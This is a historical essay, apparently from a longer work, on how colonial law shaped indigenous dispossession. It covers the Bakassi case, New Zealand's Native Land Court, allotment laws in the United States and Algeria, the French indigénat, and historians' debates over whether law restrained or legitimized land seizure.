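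The International Court of Justice agreed with Cameroon. It accepted that some protected countries, such as Morocco and Bahrain, had kept their sovereignty. But Britain had made some 350 treaties with chiefs in the Niger Delta, and the Court held that such chiefs did not head states. It found no convincing evidence of a central government in Old Calabar. Britain had considered itself the area's administrator from the start, and Nigeria could not point to anything the kings and chiefs had done in relevant matters after 1884. The Court quoted Huber's remark about internal organization and concluded that "under the law at the time" Britain could settle the boundary with Germany.

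Nigeria's own behaviour had also weakened its case. It had described the waters south of Bakassi as Cameroonian in a diplomatic note of 1962, and its official maps showed the peninsula as part of Cameroon until 1972. Its diplomats asked Cameroon's permission to visit Nigerians living there. *Separate opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh* (2002) argues that this was enough to decide the case and that the Court should not have addressed the treaty of 1884. That would have been better, because the evidence that Nigeria had accepted Cameroon's sovereignty was much stronger than the Court's account of the treaty.

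Al-Khasawneh called Huber's analysis "clearly wrong" because it confused weakness with lower legal status. The rulers wanted protection because they were weak, but they could still make treaties. In 1894 an English court had treated the sultan of Johore, who was under British protection, as a sovereign whom nobody could sue without his consent. There were protected principalities in Europe too, and nobody thought their protectors could give them away. Koroma (2002), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma*, added that Britain, by relying on the 1884 treaty against its European rivals, had recognized the rulers' authority over their land and could not deny it later.

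Britain did much the same with five Somali tribes. In agreements made in the mid-1880s, the tribes promised to cede land to no one but Britain, and Britain promised them protection. In 1897 Britain gave their grazing lands to Ethiopia. A British colonial secretary later told the House of Commons that he regretted this but that it was "impossible to undo it", as Al-Khasawneh recounts.

### Testing the intertemporal rule

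The International Court of Justice said the intertemporal rule required it to give the Niger Delta treaties the legal effect they had when Britain made them. The Malagasy judge Raymond Ranjeva voted with the majority, but warned in *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* (2002) that applying the rule literally would mean nobody had to keep a treaty with an indigenous chief.

The rule does not require that result. It determines which period's law a court applies, and the law of 1884 included the principle that parties must keep their agreements (*pacta sunt servanda*). If the treaty bound both sides when they signed it, Britain owed Old Calabar protection and had no power to give Bakassi away, so the cession broke the treaty by the standards of its own time. The same reasoning applies to the broken promises that van der Linden found in Nigeria, Equatorial Africa and Cameroon.

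If the treaty bound nobody, it gave Britain no rights, and Britain would have needed some other title to Bakassi. Occupation would have been hard to claim, because the Court had said in 1975 that land inhabited by organized peoples was not terra nullius. To reach its result, the Court needed an agreement that took rights from the rulers without stopping Britain from disposing of their land.

The best evidence that the law allowed such agreements is that European states acted as if it did. In 1890, for example, Britain and Germany settled their rival claims in East Africa by exchanging territories without asking the inhabitants. But most of this practice came after 1884, and in that year British officials were still unsure what Hewett's draft gave them. Using the later practice to interpret the treaty would mean judging it by law that developed afterwards, which the first part of Huber's rule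 forbids. Al-Khasawneh also pointed out that no African state had helped create the practice.

The second part of the rule gives Britain a better argument, which is that the rulers may have been sovereign in 1884 but had lost that status by 1913 because they no longer acted as sovereigns. The Court's evidence fits this explanation fairly well. But Britain had taken control of their foreign relations and set up its own administration. If the argument is accepted, a protector could acquire a country by taking over the ruler's functions and later treating his failure to perform them as evidence that he was no longer sovereign.

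Al-Khasawneh voted for Cameroon in the end, partly because he took the kings and chiefs' silence in 1913 as consent. They sent a delegation to London that year to discuss land tenure and could have raised Bakassi there. But the treaty barred them from writing to Germany without British approval, so they could safely complain only to Britain, which had given the land away.

Even a finding that Britain broke the treaty might not have helped the rulers of Old Calabar. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so the rulers depended on Nigeria, which had accepted Cameroon's title to Bakassi for much of its first thirty years of independence.

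## New Zealand's Native Land Court and the conversion of communal tenure

From 1865 Māori could defend their title to land in the Native Land Court, whereas the rulers of Old Calabar had no court in which to defend theirs to Bakassi. The Court's judges heard chiefs recite their genealogies and decided who owned each block under Māori custom. By 1911 Māori had lost about two-thirds of the land they held in 1860, and most of the lost land had first gone through the Court.

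### Māori customary tenure

Māori held land through extended families, *hapū* (clans made up of several families) and *iwi* (tribes). Several groups could hold different rights in the same place. One family might have sole use of a garden, while a neighbouring hapū snared birds in the bush behind it and a third group kept an eel weir on the stream. Te Arawhiti's *Heretaunga Tamatea Deed of Settlement* (2015), a government agreement with hapū in Hawke's Bay on the east coast of the North Island, describes how many people shared Lake Whatumā. Some lived around it all year, and others travelled there each season for eels, mussels, birds and bulrush pollen.

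Māori traced their land rights to discovery, descent, conquest or gift, and had to keep using the land to preserve them. They called this continued use *ahi kā*, keeping the fires burning. A family could have exclusive use of a plot, but no individual could permanently dispose of it, according to Riseborough and Hutton's *The Crown's Engagement with Customary Tenure in the Nineteenth Century* (1997).

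Under English freehold, one owner or a few co-owners hold nearly all the rights within a surveyed boundary and can sell them together. To make Lake Whatumā a freehold, somebody would have to pick a few of its users as owners and treat the rest as visitors. The Crown claimed the lake under an 1851 purchase and sold it to settlers, although Māori said the Crown's agent had promised to leave it to them. In 1893 a landowner on the shore stopped Māori from using the lake.

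### From the 1862 Act to the 1865 Act

The Native Lands Act of 1862 provided for local courts in which a panel of chiefs, chaired by a European magistrate, would decide who owned which land. These courts could give title to a "Tribe Community or Individuals". John Rogan, a government land purchase officer, ran one such court north of Auckland for a few months from June 1864. Riseborough and Hutton think this model could have worked well, because the chiefs knew the district.

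Parliament replaced it the next year. Francis Fenton, who had suggested the new Act, became chief judge and ran his court much like the Supreme Court, with European judges travelling the colony. Chiefs could now only assist the judges as assessors. The Act directed the judges to identify the owners under Māori custom and also to "encourage the extinction" of that custom. In 1870 Henry Sewell, a former attorney-general, described the Act's aims as opening most of the North Island to colonization and destroying "the principle of communism" in Māori society.

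### The Heretaunga block

The Heretaunga block was about 20,000 acres of rich plain in Hawke's Bay, where the city of Hastings now stands. The chief Karaitiana Takamoana had been illegally leasing land to settlers since 1857. His tenants at Heretaunga, led by Thomas Tanner, divided the block into twelve strips and became known as the Twelve Apostles, according to the local newspaper article *Treaty must have seemed like salvation* (1990). They needed someone to get a Crown title so that they could lease the land lawfully.

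One Māori claimant could start a case by writing to the Native Land Court, and everyone else with rights in the land then had to respond. Sir William Martin, a former chief justice, wrote that investors had "no difficulty in finding the single man needed". At Heretaunga, Karaitiana himself wanted a hearing because he expected to become the sole owner on paper and keep control of the block.

The Court would not hear a case without a surveyor's plan, and the claimants had to pay for it. Surveying was fairly cheap on an open plain, but in forest, surveyors had to cut a line four feet wide through the trees. Gilling, in *Engine of Destruction?*, reports that the owners of the 113,000-acre Pouakani block lost 20,000 acres to survey charges and other costs. Another owner, Ngakapa Whanaunga, had land surveyed for a sale that fell through. The surveyor sued him for £560, and legal costs raised the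 debt to £1,000. To recover part of the debt, the Supreme Court auctioned a town plot that earned him £87 a year in rent, and it sold for £35.

Judge T. H. Smith heard the Heretaunga case in March 1866 with two Māori assessors. Karaitiana and another chief, Tareha, claimed the block by ancestry and because they had driven out a rival in 1857. Smith refused to count any conquest after the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. The Court generally followed this "1840 rule", which avoided rewarding recent violence but let gains from earlier violence stand. In the Chatham Islands, Māori invaders had killed or enslaved the native Moriori from 1835. In 1870 Rogan, by then a judge of the Court, gave the invaders almost all the land. The Moriori told him that their customs had forbidden them to resist by force.

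The Crown granted Heretaunga to ten people on 1 April 1867. Each represented one or more hapū, and Hēnare Tomoana represented three. Their relatives thought of them as trustees, but in law the ten were the only owners.

The tenants got a 21-year lease at £1,250 a year for the first ten years. Hawke's Bay traders gave owners generous credit for goods and alcohol, then threatened to sue them over their debts unless they sold land. Some chiefs had borrowed to fight on the government's side against the Māori leader Te Kooti, and the government paid them too late to save their land. Fenton later said he had been "up in a balloon all the time" and had known nothing of such dealings.

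Karaitiana strongly opposed selling. But other owners could sell their own shares, and in December 1869 he and Hēnare signed an agreement to sell. In a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, he later complained of "unfair pressure" and a price that was far too low. A commission received more than 300 complaints about land deals in Hawke's Bay but heard only a fraction of them. Its chairman, Justice Richmond, criticized how the Court had applied the Act but saw no reason to cancel any of the sales.

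### Why staying away could cost a group its land

Fenton ruled that judges could consider only evidence presented in court. They could not look for missing owners or use their own knowledge. If a hapū boycotted a hearing, or did not know about it, the judge could award its land to whoever attended.

Notice of hearings was often poor. The claimants who lived on the Owhaoko and Kaimanawa blocks had two days to reach a sitting in Hastings, on the other side of the mountains. People more than a hundred miles up the Whanganui River learned too late of a hearing on the coast. They asked for another in 1875 and were refused five years later. Supporters of the Māori king in the Waikato stayed away because they did not accept the government's right to decide who owned their land, and the Court left them off the titles.

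Attending was expensive too. The Court listed all its cases for the first day of a sitting, so families might camp in a European town for weeks, paying for food, lawyers and interpreters. Some who had come to prevent a sale had to sell part of their land to cover the cost. By the end of 1870 the Court had issued 2,619 titles for nearly two and a half million acres. It had granted only six rehearings, two of which changed the result.

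### The ten-owner rule

Section 23 of the 1865 Act limited each title to ten named people. For blocks of more than 5,000 acres, the Court could instead name a tribe as owner, but did so only two or three times. The limit helped buyers, who would otherwise have had to negotiate with everyone who held rights in the land. Martin thought the limit was reasonable if the ten were trustees. Without a trust, he argued, the Court was depriving many people of their property while certifying that it had found the owners.

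Fenton refused to treat the owners named on a title as trustees. When Parliament required the Court in 1867 to register everyone with an interest, he objected that this would "make perpetual the communal holdings". He blamed Māori for the problem, saying they should have divided large blocks until no piece had more than ten owners.

This was a poor defence because division required more surveys, which Fenton himself said could cost almost as much as the land was worth, and no boundary could separate a family's garden from another hapū's right to hunt there. He also admitted that once the Court had decided which group owned a block, it could identify only the individual owners that the group chose to disclose. In Hawke's Bay alone, the Court gave more than 330,000 acres to ten or fewer owners per block between 1866 and 1870, according to New Zealand's *Heretaunga Tamatea Claims Settlement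 Act 2018*. In that Act, the Crown acknowledged that it had breached the Treaty by failing to protect the wider community of owners.

### The 1873 Act and buying by shares

The Native Land Act of 1873 required the Court to list every owner. A buyer who wanted a whole block now needed all their signatures, which slowed sales. The Court usually gave everyone an equal share, so a child could own as much as a chief. But each owner could sell without asking the others, and the buyer could then have the Court partition the block and give him land equal to the shares he had bought.

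Suppose 20 people own 2,000 acres in equal shares. A share is worth £100 to each of them while the block stays whole, because everyone can use the fertile river flats as well as the hills. A settler offers £80 a share. Fifteen owners refuse, but five owe money to a storekeeper and accept. The Court cuts out 500 acres for the settler, including all the river flats. The other fifteen now share 1,500 acres of hills, and each share is worth only £60. If the settler then offers £65 a share, each of them is better off selling. He gets the whole block for £1,375, though its owners valued it at £2,000 and three-quarters of them wanted to keep it.

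An owner who expects this to happen has a reason to take the £80 at the start. The historian Alan Ward, whom Riseborough and Hutton quote, found that chiefs who had resisted for years often sold in old age, because the land was being lost anyway and they wanted a share of the money. The government also bought this way, paying individual owners advances that bound them to sell to it and then applying for partition.

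Inheritance made the shares smaller. Under Māori custom, land went to the children who lived on and used it, but Fenton divided it equally among all the children. If the 20 owners and their children each had four heirs, the same block would have 320 owners within two generations, with about six acres each. Few people could live on that, and until 1894 the law gave the owners no way to manage their land as a group, as NZHistory explains.

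Even large landholders could have trouble defending land they had kept. Hāmiora Mangakāhia, who relied on a title under the 1873 Act, sued a timber company for building a railway across his land. The Court of Appeal began hearing the case in December 1881 and ruled for the company within five weeks.

### How much land Māori lost, and how

| Year | Land Māori held | Main changes since the previous date |
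|---|---|---|
| 1840 | about 66 million acres, nearly the whole country | |
| 1860 | about 21 million acres | The Crown bought almost all of the South Island and part of the North |
| 1891 | about 11 million acres | The Crown confiscated land during the wars; settlers and the Crown bought land that had gone through the Court |
| 1911 | about 7 million acres | The Crown bought more, often share by share |
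| Today | about 3.5 million acres | Further sales, and compulsory purchases for public works |

The confiscations began under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, which let the government take land in districts where it judged Māori to be in rebellion. The government took about 3.2 million acres, including 1,275,000 in Taranaki, and some of the land belonged to people who had not fought the government. It later returned or paid for about half. But the returned land came with new titles that let the holders sell it, and most of it eventually left Māori ownership.

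By these figures, Māori lost about 45 million acres before 1860, almost all of it through sales to the Crown, and another 14 million by 1911. Confiscation accounts for perhaps a tenth of the later loss, and most of the rest was land that the Court had investigated. Crown purchase before the Court opened was therefore the largest cause overall. But much of that land was in the South Island, where few Māori lived. In the North Island the Crown had bought only about 7 million acres by 1860, so Māori there lost more land after the Court opened than before.

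### How much the Court was to blame

Historians disagree about whether law or force did more to dispossess Māori. Johnston's *To New Zealand for Land* (2019) contrasts Banner, who calls the law the main means of dispossession, with the historian James Belich, who emphasizes the army. Belich points out that the Court opened during wars in which nearly 18,000 British soldiers fought.

Hawke's Bay is a good test of the Court's effect, because many of its chiefs supported the government and the Crown confiscated little land there. By 1859 the Crown had bought about 956,000 acres, almost 70 percent of the Heretaunga Tamatea district, sometimes secretly and from people who did not speak for the other owners. These purchases caused fighting among Māori in 1857. The chiefs then agreed to sell no more, and sales had stopped by 1860. Sales resumed after the Court arrived in 1866, and by 1873 settlers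 had secured all the valuable grazing land. The Court therefore cannot explain most of the district's losses, but it seems to have broken the chiefs' ban on sales.

Belich is right that the Court depended on colonial power. Settlers outnumbered Māori by 1860 and were about ten times as numerous by 1881. They controlled Parliament, which could amend the land laws whenever Māori found a way to resist them. Debt does not fully explain the sales, because creditors could not take communal land until someone had become its legal owner.

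The Court's defenders said Māori wanted its titles. Judge Frederick Maning reported in 1867 that most younger and middle-aged Māori were eager to escape communal tenure, and an official inquiry in 1871 found people generally satisfied. But Maning was not a neutral witness, since he called communal landholding barbarism. The inquiry also found that Hawke's Bay Māori knew little about the Acts because nobody had given them a translation.

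By the end of 1870, Māori had made 3,489 applications to the Court. Karaitiana wanted a title so that he could lease land legally. Carpenter (2019) stresses the part Māori played in changing the land laws and rejects a simple choice between individual and communal ownership. Many Māori wanted a title that banks and tenants would accept while the community kept control of sales. In the 1880s Wi Pere, an East Coast leader, and the lawyer William Rees proposed incorporating owners under an elected committee. The 1865 Act had allowed tribal ownership of large blocks, so the Court's worst effects came from the kind of title it chose.

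The Native Land Court, renamed the Māori Land Court in the mid-twentieth century, now works to keep land in Māori hands. Under a 1993 law, owners with three-quarters of the shares must generally consent before a whole block can be sold, so the settler in the example could not have bought it. But ownership is still divided into small inherited shares, and one block can have hundreds of owners.

### The Dawes Act and the Warnier law

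In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide Native American reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, and the owner could not sell it during that time. It opened much of the "surplus" land to settlers. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for people they judged competent, and many of these owners then sold their plots or lost them for unpaid taxes. Native land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. About 60 million acres of the loss was surplus land, and about 27 million was individual plots.

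Reformers had expected private plots to make Native people prosperous farmers. The economist Leonard Carlson found in 1981 that Native farming declined after allotment. Grant Miller, Jack Shane and Matthew Snipp estimated in 2024 that the policy raised several measures of Native mortality by about a fifth to a third. The best evidence for private title comes from Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck, who found in 1992 that reservation land held in trust for tribes produced 85 to 90 percent less per acre than land under full private ownership, and that land held in trust for individuals produced 30 to 40 percent less. Part of the gap may reflect which land became private, and higher output does not help people who have already lost the land.

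France passed a similar measure in Algeria, the Warnier law of 1873, which placed land under French property law and so allowed any co-owner to demand a division. If the land could not easily be divided, a court could auction all of it. Settlers gained about a million hectares (2.5 million acres) between 1871 and 1898, roughly twice as much as in the previous forty years. The law explains only part of this gain, because the state confiscated more than 400,000 hectares after a revolt in 1871.

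In Algeria, a buyer could force the sale of jointly owned land after buying a single share. In a frequently cited case near Mostaganem in the 1880s, 513 Algerians owned 292 hectares together. A lawyer's clerk bought one person's share for 20 francs and forced an auction. The legal costs came to 11,000 francs, and the clerk bought the whole property for 80 francs.

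## The French indigénat and separate law for subjects

The 513 Algerians who lost their land near Mostaganem were French nationals, but they were subjects rather than citizens. France had annexed Algeria in 1834, and in 1862 a court in Algiers held that Algerian Muslims and Jews could have no other nationality. A citizen accused of an offence got a trial before a judge, but an official could jail a subject without a trial for acts that were not crimes in France. These special punishments became known as the *indigénat*, from *indigène*, the French word for a native.

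### French nationals without citizenship

The senatus-consulte of 14 July 1865, an act of Napoleon III's Senate, let Muslims and Jews apply for citizenship if they gave up their personal status, the religious law that governed their marriages and inheritance. According to Weil (2003), in *Le statut des musulmans en Algérie coloniale*, a Muslim applicant could remain Muslim but had to live under the French civil code. This meant giving up five practices, including polygamy, a husband's right to end a marriage at will, and the preference for male heirs.

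Only 2,396 Muslims became citizens between 1865 and 1915, out of a population of about three million in 1865. Most were soldiers, officials or converts to Catholicism. The usual explanation is that few Muslims would give up their personal status. Weil adds that officials obstructed those who were willing. An application required eight documents, an inquiry into the applicant's morals and family, and a decree signed by the head of state. In September 1871 groups of Kabyles, a Berber people, came to the town of Bougie to apply, and the army jailed their most influential men. One magistrate's office left 72 applications untouched for two to four years. We cannot tell from the totals which explanation matters more, because officials turned people away before they could apply. But France could have dropped the condition about personal status, as it had in four towns in Senegal and five in India,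 where local people could vote and keep their own family law.

On 24 October 1870 the Crémieux decree made Algeria's Jews citizens as a group, adding about 35,000 people to the colony's French population of some 90,000. The Vichy government repealed it in October 1940, and Algerian Jews regained their citizenship three years later. In 1889 Parliament automatically gave citizenship to the Algerian-born children of European immigrants, unless they refused it on reaching adulthood. The law excluded Muslims, who had to apply for citizenship even if their families had lived in Algeria for centuries.

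A Muslim who converted to Catholicism could remain a Muslim in law and stay subject to the indigénat. In 1903 the appeal court in Algiers ruled that "Muslim" was not a purely religious term and covered everyone of Muslim origin who had not obtained citizenship. Ofrath (2017), in *Demarcating the cité française*, argues that the effort to exclude the Muslim majority led jurists to use religion and ethnicity as legal tests of citizenship.

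### Special offences and who punished them

The indigénat began as war powers. From 1834 the army and the governor in Algeria could intern people, fine them and seize their property without a hearing. Merle (2004) traces how these powers outlasted the conquest in *De la « légalisation » de la violence en contexte colonial*. In 1844 Marshal Thomas-Robert Bugeaud issued a list of offences and fines, partly to restrain his own officers and the Arab chiefs who worked for them. A law of 28 June 1881 then gave civilian officials similar powers for seven years.

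These officials ran the "mixed communes", large rural districts with few Europeans. Some covered 150,000 hectares and had more than 30,000 inhabitants. The 1882 list contained 41 offences. A Muslim could go to jail for leaving his commune without a travel permit, holding an unauthorized meeting, or speaking offensively to an off-duty official. Repeating a complaint the authorities had already settled was also an offence. The administrator brought the charge, decided it, and imposed up to five days in jail or a fine of 15 francs. In communes with more settlers, a justice of the peace judged these offences.

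The governor-general could punish more severely, and no list defined the offences. He could intern people without trial for as long as he chose. He could fine a whole tribe for a forest fire, although French criminal law punished only the offender. Bugeaud had defended collective fines by claiming that Muslim tradition held groups responsible for their members.

The governor could also sequester land. France's constitution of 1814 had abolished confiscation as a criminal penalty, so a settler did not risk losing his farm this way. The government used sequestration for the large confiscations after the Algerian revolt of 1871.

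No one could appeal against an administrator's punishment until 1888, when Parliament allowed appeals to his superiors, but not to a court. Alexandre Isaac, a senator for Guadeloupe, explained that few people would appeal because a man had to dare to complain, and then write or travel. If he could not write, he needed a permit to leave his commune, and the official he was complaining about could refuse it.

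Another senator read out a report from Algerian newspapers about an administrator and his deputy in the province of Constantine who used prisoners to water their vegetable gardens. In summer they kept about twenty men in a cell that could barely hold twelve standing. Officials who wanted to hold someone longer than five days entered several five-day sentences in the register.

### The spread across the empire

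The historian Sylvie Thénault argues in *The Indigénat in the French Empire* (2017) that the indigénat developed at the same time in Algeria and Cochinchina, now southern Vietnam. Historians had long assumed that France invented it in Algeria and then exported it. The timing supports Thénault's argument, since the decree for Cochinchina came a month before the Algerian law. The governor of New Caledonia also later asked Paris for Cochinchina's rules rather than Algeria's.

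| Colony | Introduced | Officials' powers |
|---|---|---|
| Cochinchina | May 1881 | Disciplinary punishment by administrators |
| Algeria | June 1881 | 41 offences in 1882; Parliament removed about half in 1888 |
| New Caledonia | 1887 | 9 offences at first, 21 by 1928; up to 15 days in jail and a 100-franc fine |
| French West Africa | Senegal 1887, whole federation 1904 | About 50 offences, cut to 12 in 1924; up to 15 days in jail or a 100-franc fine |
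| Annam and Tonkin (central and northern Vietnam) | after 1897 | Only internment, sequestration and collective fines, according to *L'indigénat* |

In New Caledonia the state had crushed an 1878 revolt by the Kanak, the indigenous people, and was moving them into reserves. Their numbers fell from an estimated 50,000 in 1853 to under 28,000 in 1901. Gendarmes enforced the indigénat, which made it an offence for a Kanak to disobey an order, leave his district without permission or enter a bar.

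In 1907 a colonial inspector named Revel found that gendarmes were also using these powers for ordinary crimes. They recorded rapes as "troubles in the tribe" to keep the cases out of court. In 1905 a settler had accused Kanaks of killing his cattle. Officials hid the case from the prosecutor, decided that 15 days in jail was too little, and exiled the accused to the New Hebrides to work for settlers there. No law allowed this penalty, and Revel concluded that the officials had broken the law deliberately.

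In West Africa, the *commandant*, the head of a district, imposed the punishments. Mann (2009), in *What Was the Indigénat?*, records that one commandant had people slap the water of a marsh all night to quiet the frogs. In 1932 an African guard packed people who had not paid their taxes into a small building, where ten of them suffocated. Many commandants had people tied up, often in a painful sitting position, until they or their families paid what they owed.

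Complete totals of punishments are hard to find because New Caledonia's registers have disappeared and many commandants resisted keeping records. Mann's partial figures show that more than half the punishments recorded in West Africa in the mid-1930s concerned taxes or compulsory labour. In San, a district of about 148,000 people in what is now Mali, only about a fifth of the punishments between 1941 and 1944 were even loosely connected to taxes, although the war had increased the demands on farmers. Nearly as many people there went to jail or paid fines for refusing an order. In one village, 31 men spent six days tied up and paid heavy fines for interfering with army recruitment.

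### A temporary exception

French lawyers knew that the indigénat broke their own principles, since it gave the same officials judicial and administrative power. In 1888 Senator Le Breton called it a "juridical monstrosity", and legal textbooks later repeated the phrase. Its defenders mostly replied that it was temporary. They said that Algeria had just come out of a war and that its people would move to ordinary justice as they became more civilized.

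They also had practical arguments. One deputy said in 1888 that judges arrived from France knowing no Arabic and depended on unreliable interpreters, while an administrator knew the people and answered to his superiors. He added that a mixed commune was as large as a French department and would be expensive to staff with judges. The cost was a real difficulty, but it does not explain why some acts were offences only when Muslims committed them. Isaac objected to this too, and asked what legal protection Algerians got from being French, if they were French.

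The government defended the indigénat in Cochinchina as a way to preserve officials' prestige. *Citoyens et sujets de l'Empire français* (Saada, 2003) quotes the official report on the 1881 decree, which warned that an official who had to go to a magistrate over every small offence would soon lose all authority over a conquered people. France used this argument to justify the indigénat for as long as it ruled. Louis Rinn, an official in Algeria quoted in Contretemps, thought that applying ordinary law to Algerians would be "an imprudence and a mistake".

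Parliament renewed the Algerian law in 1888 and 1890, and kept renewing it after that. Merle points out that supporters used each renewal to announce that the regime would soon end. She thinks France never turned the indigénat into a proper code because doing so would have meant admitting that it was permanent.

The promise was easy to postpone because the officials who judged whether subjects were ready for ordinary law would lose power if they said yes. In 1907 the head of native affairs in New Caledonia answered Revel's criticisms by saying that the Kanak mentality had hardly changed in twenty years, so the system should continue "for some time". Thirty years later, the government of French Sudan (now Mali) asked its commandants about reform. Eight wanted no change, eight wanted moderate reform, and only one, F. H. Troupeau of San, called for abolition. He wrote that nobody should be both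 judge and party in a case, and that he had never used the indigénat.

Governments offered exemptions in the meantime. West African veterans received one in 1918, and the administration gradually exempted women from most of the penalties by 1936, though officials later partly reversed both concessions. From 1934 to 1938 the administration also exempted 400 to 500 individuals a year, with their families, and its director of political affairs expected this to exempt a significant part of the population soon. French West Africa had about 15 million people, so if each exemption had covered ten people, exempting everyone at that rate would have taken some 3,000 years.

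### Abolition

In Algeria, a 1919 law gave a large group of Muslim men the vote in local elections and exempted them from the indigénat. From 1927, justices of the peace judged the special offences that remained. An ordinance of 7 March 1944 placed Muslims under the same criminal courts and laws as other French people. It also let about 60,000 Muslims vote alongside the settlers. The other 1.2 million Muslim men over 21 voted separately, and from 1945 the two electorates had the same number of seats in Parliament.

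Elsewhere, the provisional government abolished the indigénat by decrees in December 1945 and early 1946. African politicians newly elected to seats in Paris introduced two laws that went further. Félix Houphouët-Boigny's law abolished forced labour in April 1946, and Lamine Guèye's made all French nationals citizens in May. Some commandants still jailed people, and in San, officials used forced labour to put up most of the administration's buildings in 1947.

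### Law or licensed arbitrariness

Historians disagree about whether the indigénat belonged to the rule of law. Saada (2002), in *The Empire of Law*, argues that law was central to French colonial rule and bound the colonizers too. In 1897, for example, Indochina's chief prosecutor threatened to discipline magistrates who lived with local women, because he thought it damaged their authority. The codes punished disrespect towards officials in increasing detail, but in Saada's view they also set some limits on what officials could do. Merle similarly sees the indigénat as both a tool of domination and an attempt to control the violence that had come with conquest.

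Mann thinks this gives law too much credit. In West Africa, he argues, law was a tool and an "alibi", and constant talk of reform helped officials keep using coercion. The shorter list of 1924 illustrates his point. One of its twelve offences was "any act of a nature to weaken respect for French authority", which a commandant could apply to almost anything. The phrase "a legal arbitrariness", from the title of Thénault's *Le régime de l'indigénat, un arbitraire légal* (2023), combines the two views.

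Written limits sometimes helped. In 1909 a gendarme's inquiry led to five years' internment for Amane, a Kanak chief, and the ministry in Paris objected and sent his case to the courts. In 1942 officials in Dakar forbade commandants to use the indigénat to make people grow inedible crops for export. But limits worked only when a superior learned of a case and cared about it, and by then most people had served their sentences. Mann's account is therefore closer to what a farmer in San experienced, but the word "alibi" understates how much commandants depended on the legal text. After abolition one of them complained that Africans now said *fanga bana*, "authority no longer exists", because the man who gave orders could no longer punish.

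### Mamdani's citizens and subjects

In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani based a general account of colonial Africa on the division between two kinds of law. He argues that colonial states governed townspeople, mostly Europeans, through civil law and individual rights, and the rural majority through "customary" law enforced by chiefs. Under British indirect rule, a chief could make rules, collect taxes, judge disputes and punish people with the colonial government's backing. Mamdani calls this "decentralized despotism". Peasants got access to land through membership of a tribe, so that access also depended on the chief. In Mamdani's view, other colonial powers later adopted much the same system, and apartheid in South Africa was a version of it.

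The indigénat only partly fits this account. Mamdani describes it as writing everyday colonial practice into law, and Mann agrees about the practice but thinks the text set limits rather than rules. From 1912, the indigénat in West Africa protected the power of French officials, who used chiefs as their agents, and it was never presented as African custom. France used customary law for other matters. Saada shows that its administrators collected local customs and applied them as judges, so the same commandant could settle a family's inheritance under custom and jail people under the indigénat.

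Mann's evidence also suggests that a division into two classes is too simple. Veterans, licensed merchants, school graduates and the voters of Senegal's four towns all had some legal protection that farmers lacked. African Christians asked for exemption, arguing that they were no longer "native", and the administration refused. Mamdani could answer that these groups were tiny. The records for San show only five men with individual exemptions in the last ten years of the indigénat.

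In 2003 the historian Thomas Spear argued that scholars had exaggerated how freely colonial governments and chiefs could invent custom, because chiefs needed their people's cooperation and the people had their own ideas of what custom required. A villager could tell a chief that he was misusing custom, but a Kanak jailed by a gendarme for disobedience could not make that argument, because the offence came from a French decree.

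## Whether colonial law restrained dispossession or only legitimized it

Historians disagree over whether colonial law restrained the taking of land. Some think that governments which claimed to act lawfully had to accept limits on what they took. Others think that law mainly helped them take more and keep it. Historians of the indigénat have a similar disagreement over whether written rules limited French officials or excused their conduct.

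### The case for restraint

The best-known argument that law acted as a restraint comes from a study of England, *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), by the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson. It examines the Black Act of 1723, which imposed the death penalty for deer stealing, tree cutting and similar offences. The offenders were often defending customary rights to use the forests. Thompson called the Act a bad law that bad judges had made worse.

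He nevertheless ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good". The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The rhetoric and the rules of a society* quotes his argument that rulers use law to make their power look legitimate, but that a plainly biased law convinces nobody. Courts therefore have to follow their own rules and sometimes decide against the powerful. England's rulers became "the prisoners of their own rhetoric", because they would have lost legitimacy by breaking the rules that gave it to them. Cottagers who could find money and a lawyer occasionally won in court.

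Many on the left treated Thompson as an apostate. Cole (2001), in *An Unqualified Human Good*, argues that they misread him. On Cole's reading, Thompson claimed only that rulers bound by rules, even unjust ones, differ from rulers who can do as they like. Thompson thought this was true in the empire too, and pointed out that Gandhi and Nehru had used the language of English law against British rule.

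Other historians have found similar uses of law in the colonies. *Native Claims* (2012), a collection edited by Saliha Belmessous, describes indigenous people making legal arguments against dispossession from the sixteenth century to the twentieth. Fitzmaurice found that European opinion on the justice of empire was much more divided than historians had believed, so indigenous people could sometimes quote European jurists in support.

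Thompson's argument is weaker for colonies than for England, though, because it depends on rulers needing the consent of the people they rule. A colonial government with enough soldiers mainly had to convince settlers, investors, rival powers and voters at home, many of whom wanted the land.

### The case that law only legitimized

The opposing view is that law made dispossession easier to carry out and harder to reverse. A settler with a registered deed could call on the police to guard his farm, borrow against it and sell it. After a few sales, the land belonged to people who had paid for it in good faith, and judges became reluctant to take it from them. Indigenous people who went to court could lose their land and also give the government a precedent for later cases.

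Nichols (2020), in *Theft Is Property!*, adds that dispossession created the property it transferred. He starts from the objection that colonization should not be called theft, because theft seems to require an owner and many indigenous people say that nobody can own the earth exclusively. Windschuttle has argued that Aboriginal Australians had no concept of landownership. According to the Goenpul scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson, whom Nichols discusses, this argument is meant to show that if there were no owners, there was no theft and no need for a treaty.

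Nichols argues that colonizers turned land into something people could buy and sell as they took it. Its earlier holders became its "original owners" only in retrospect, once the law described their loss in terms of property. He cites the Seneca leader Sagoyewatha, who complained in 1811 that white people "buy and sell false rights to our lands". Investors were then trading the exclusive right to buy Seneca land, although the Seneca had not agreed to sell it.

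This describes the Native Land Court well, since the Court created saleable shares that Māori custom had not recognized. Many indigenous people plainly had definite land rights before colonization, and Nichols's argument does not require otherwise. But they usually lacked a title that one person could sell to a stranger.

### The Maasai case

In 1904 Maasai leaders in British East Africa, now Kenya, signed an agreement to leave the central Rift Valley for two reserves, one to the south and one at Laikipia in the north. The British promised that the arrangement would last "so long as the Maasai as a race shall exist". But the British commissioner had signed subject to the Secretary of State's approval, according to the text in One More Voice's *Treaty/Agreement of 10 and 15 August 1904* (1904).

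In 1911 the government obtained a second agreement and moved the northern Maasai out of Laikipia at gunpoint, largely to make room for white settlers. The historian Lotte Hughes estimates in *2023 Marks 110 Years Since the Maasai Case 1913* (The Elephant, 2023) that the Maasai lost at least half their land, and perhaps 70 percent, in the two moves.

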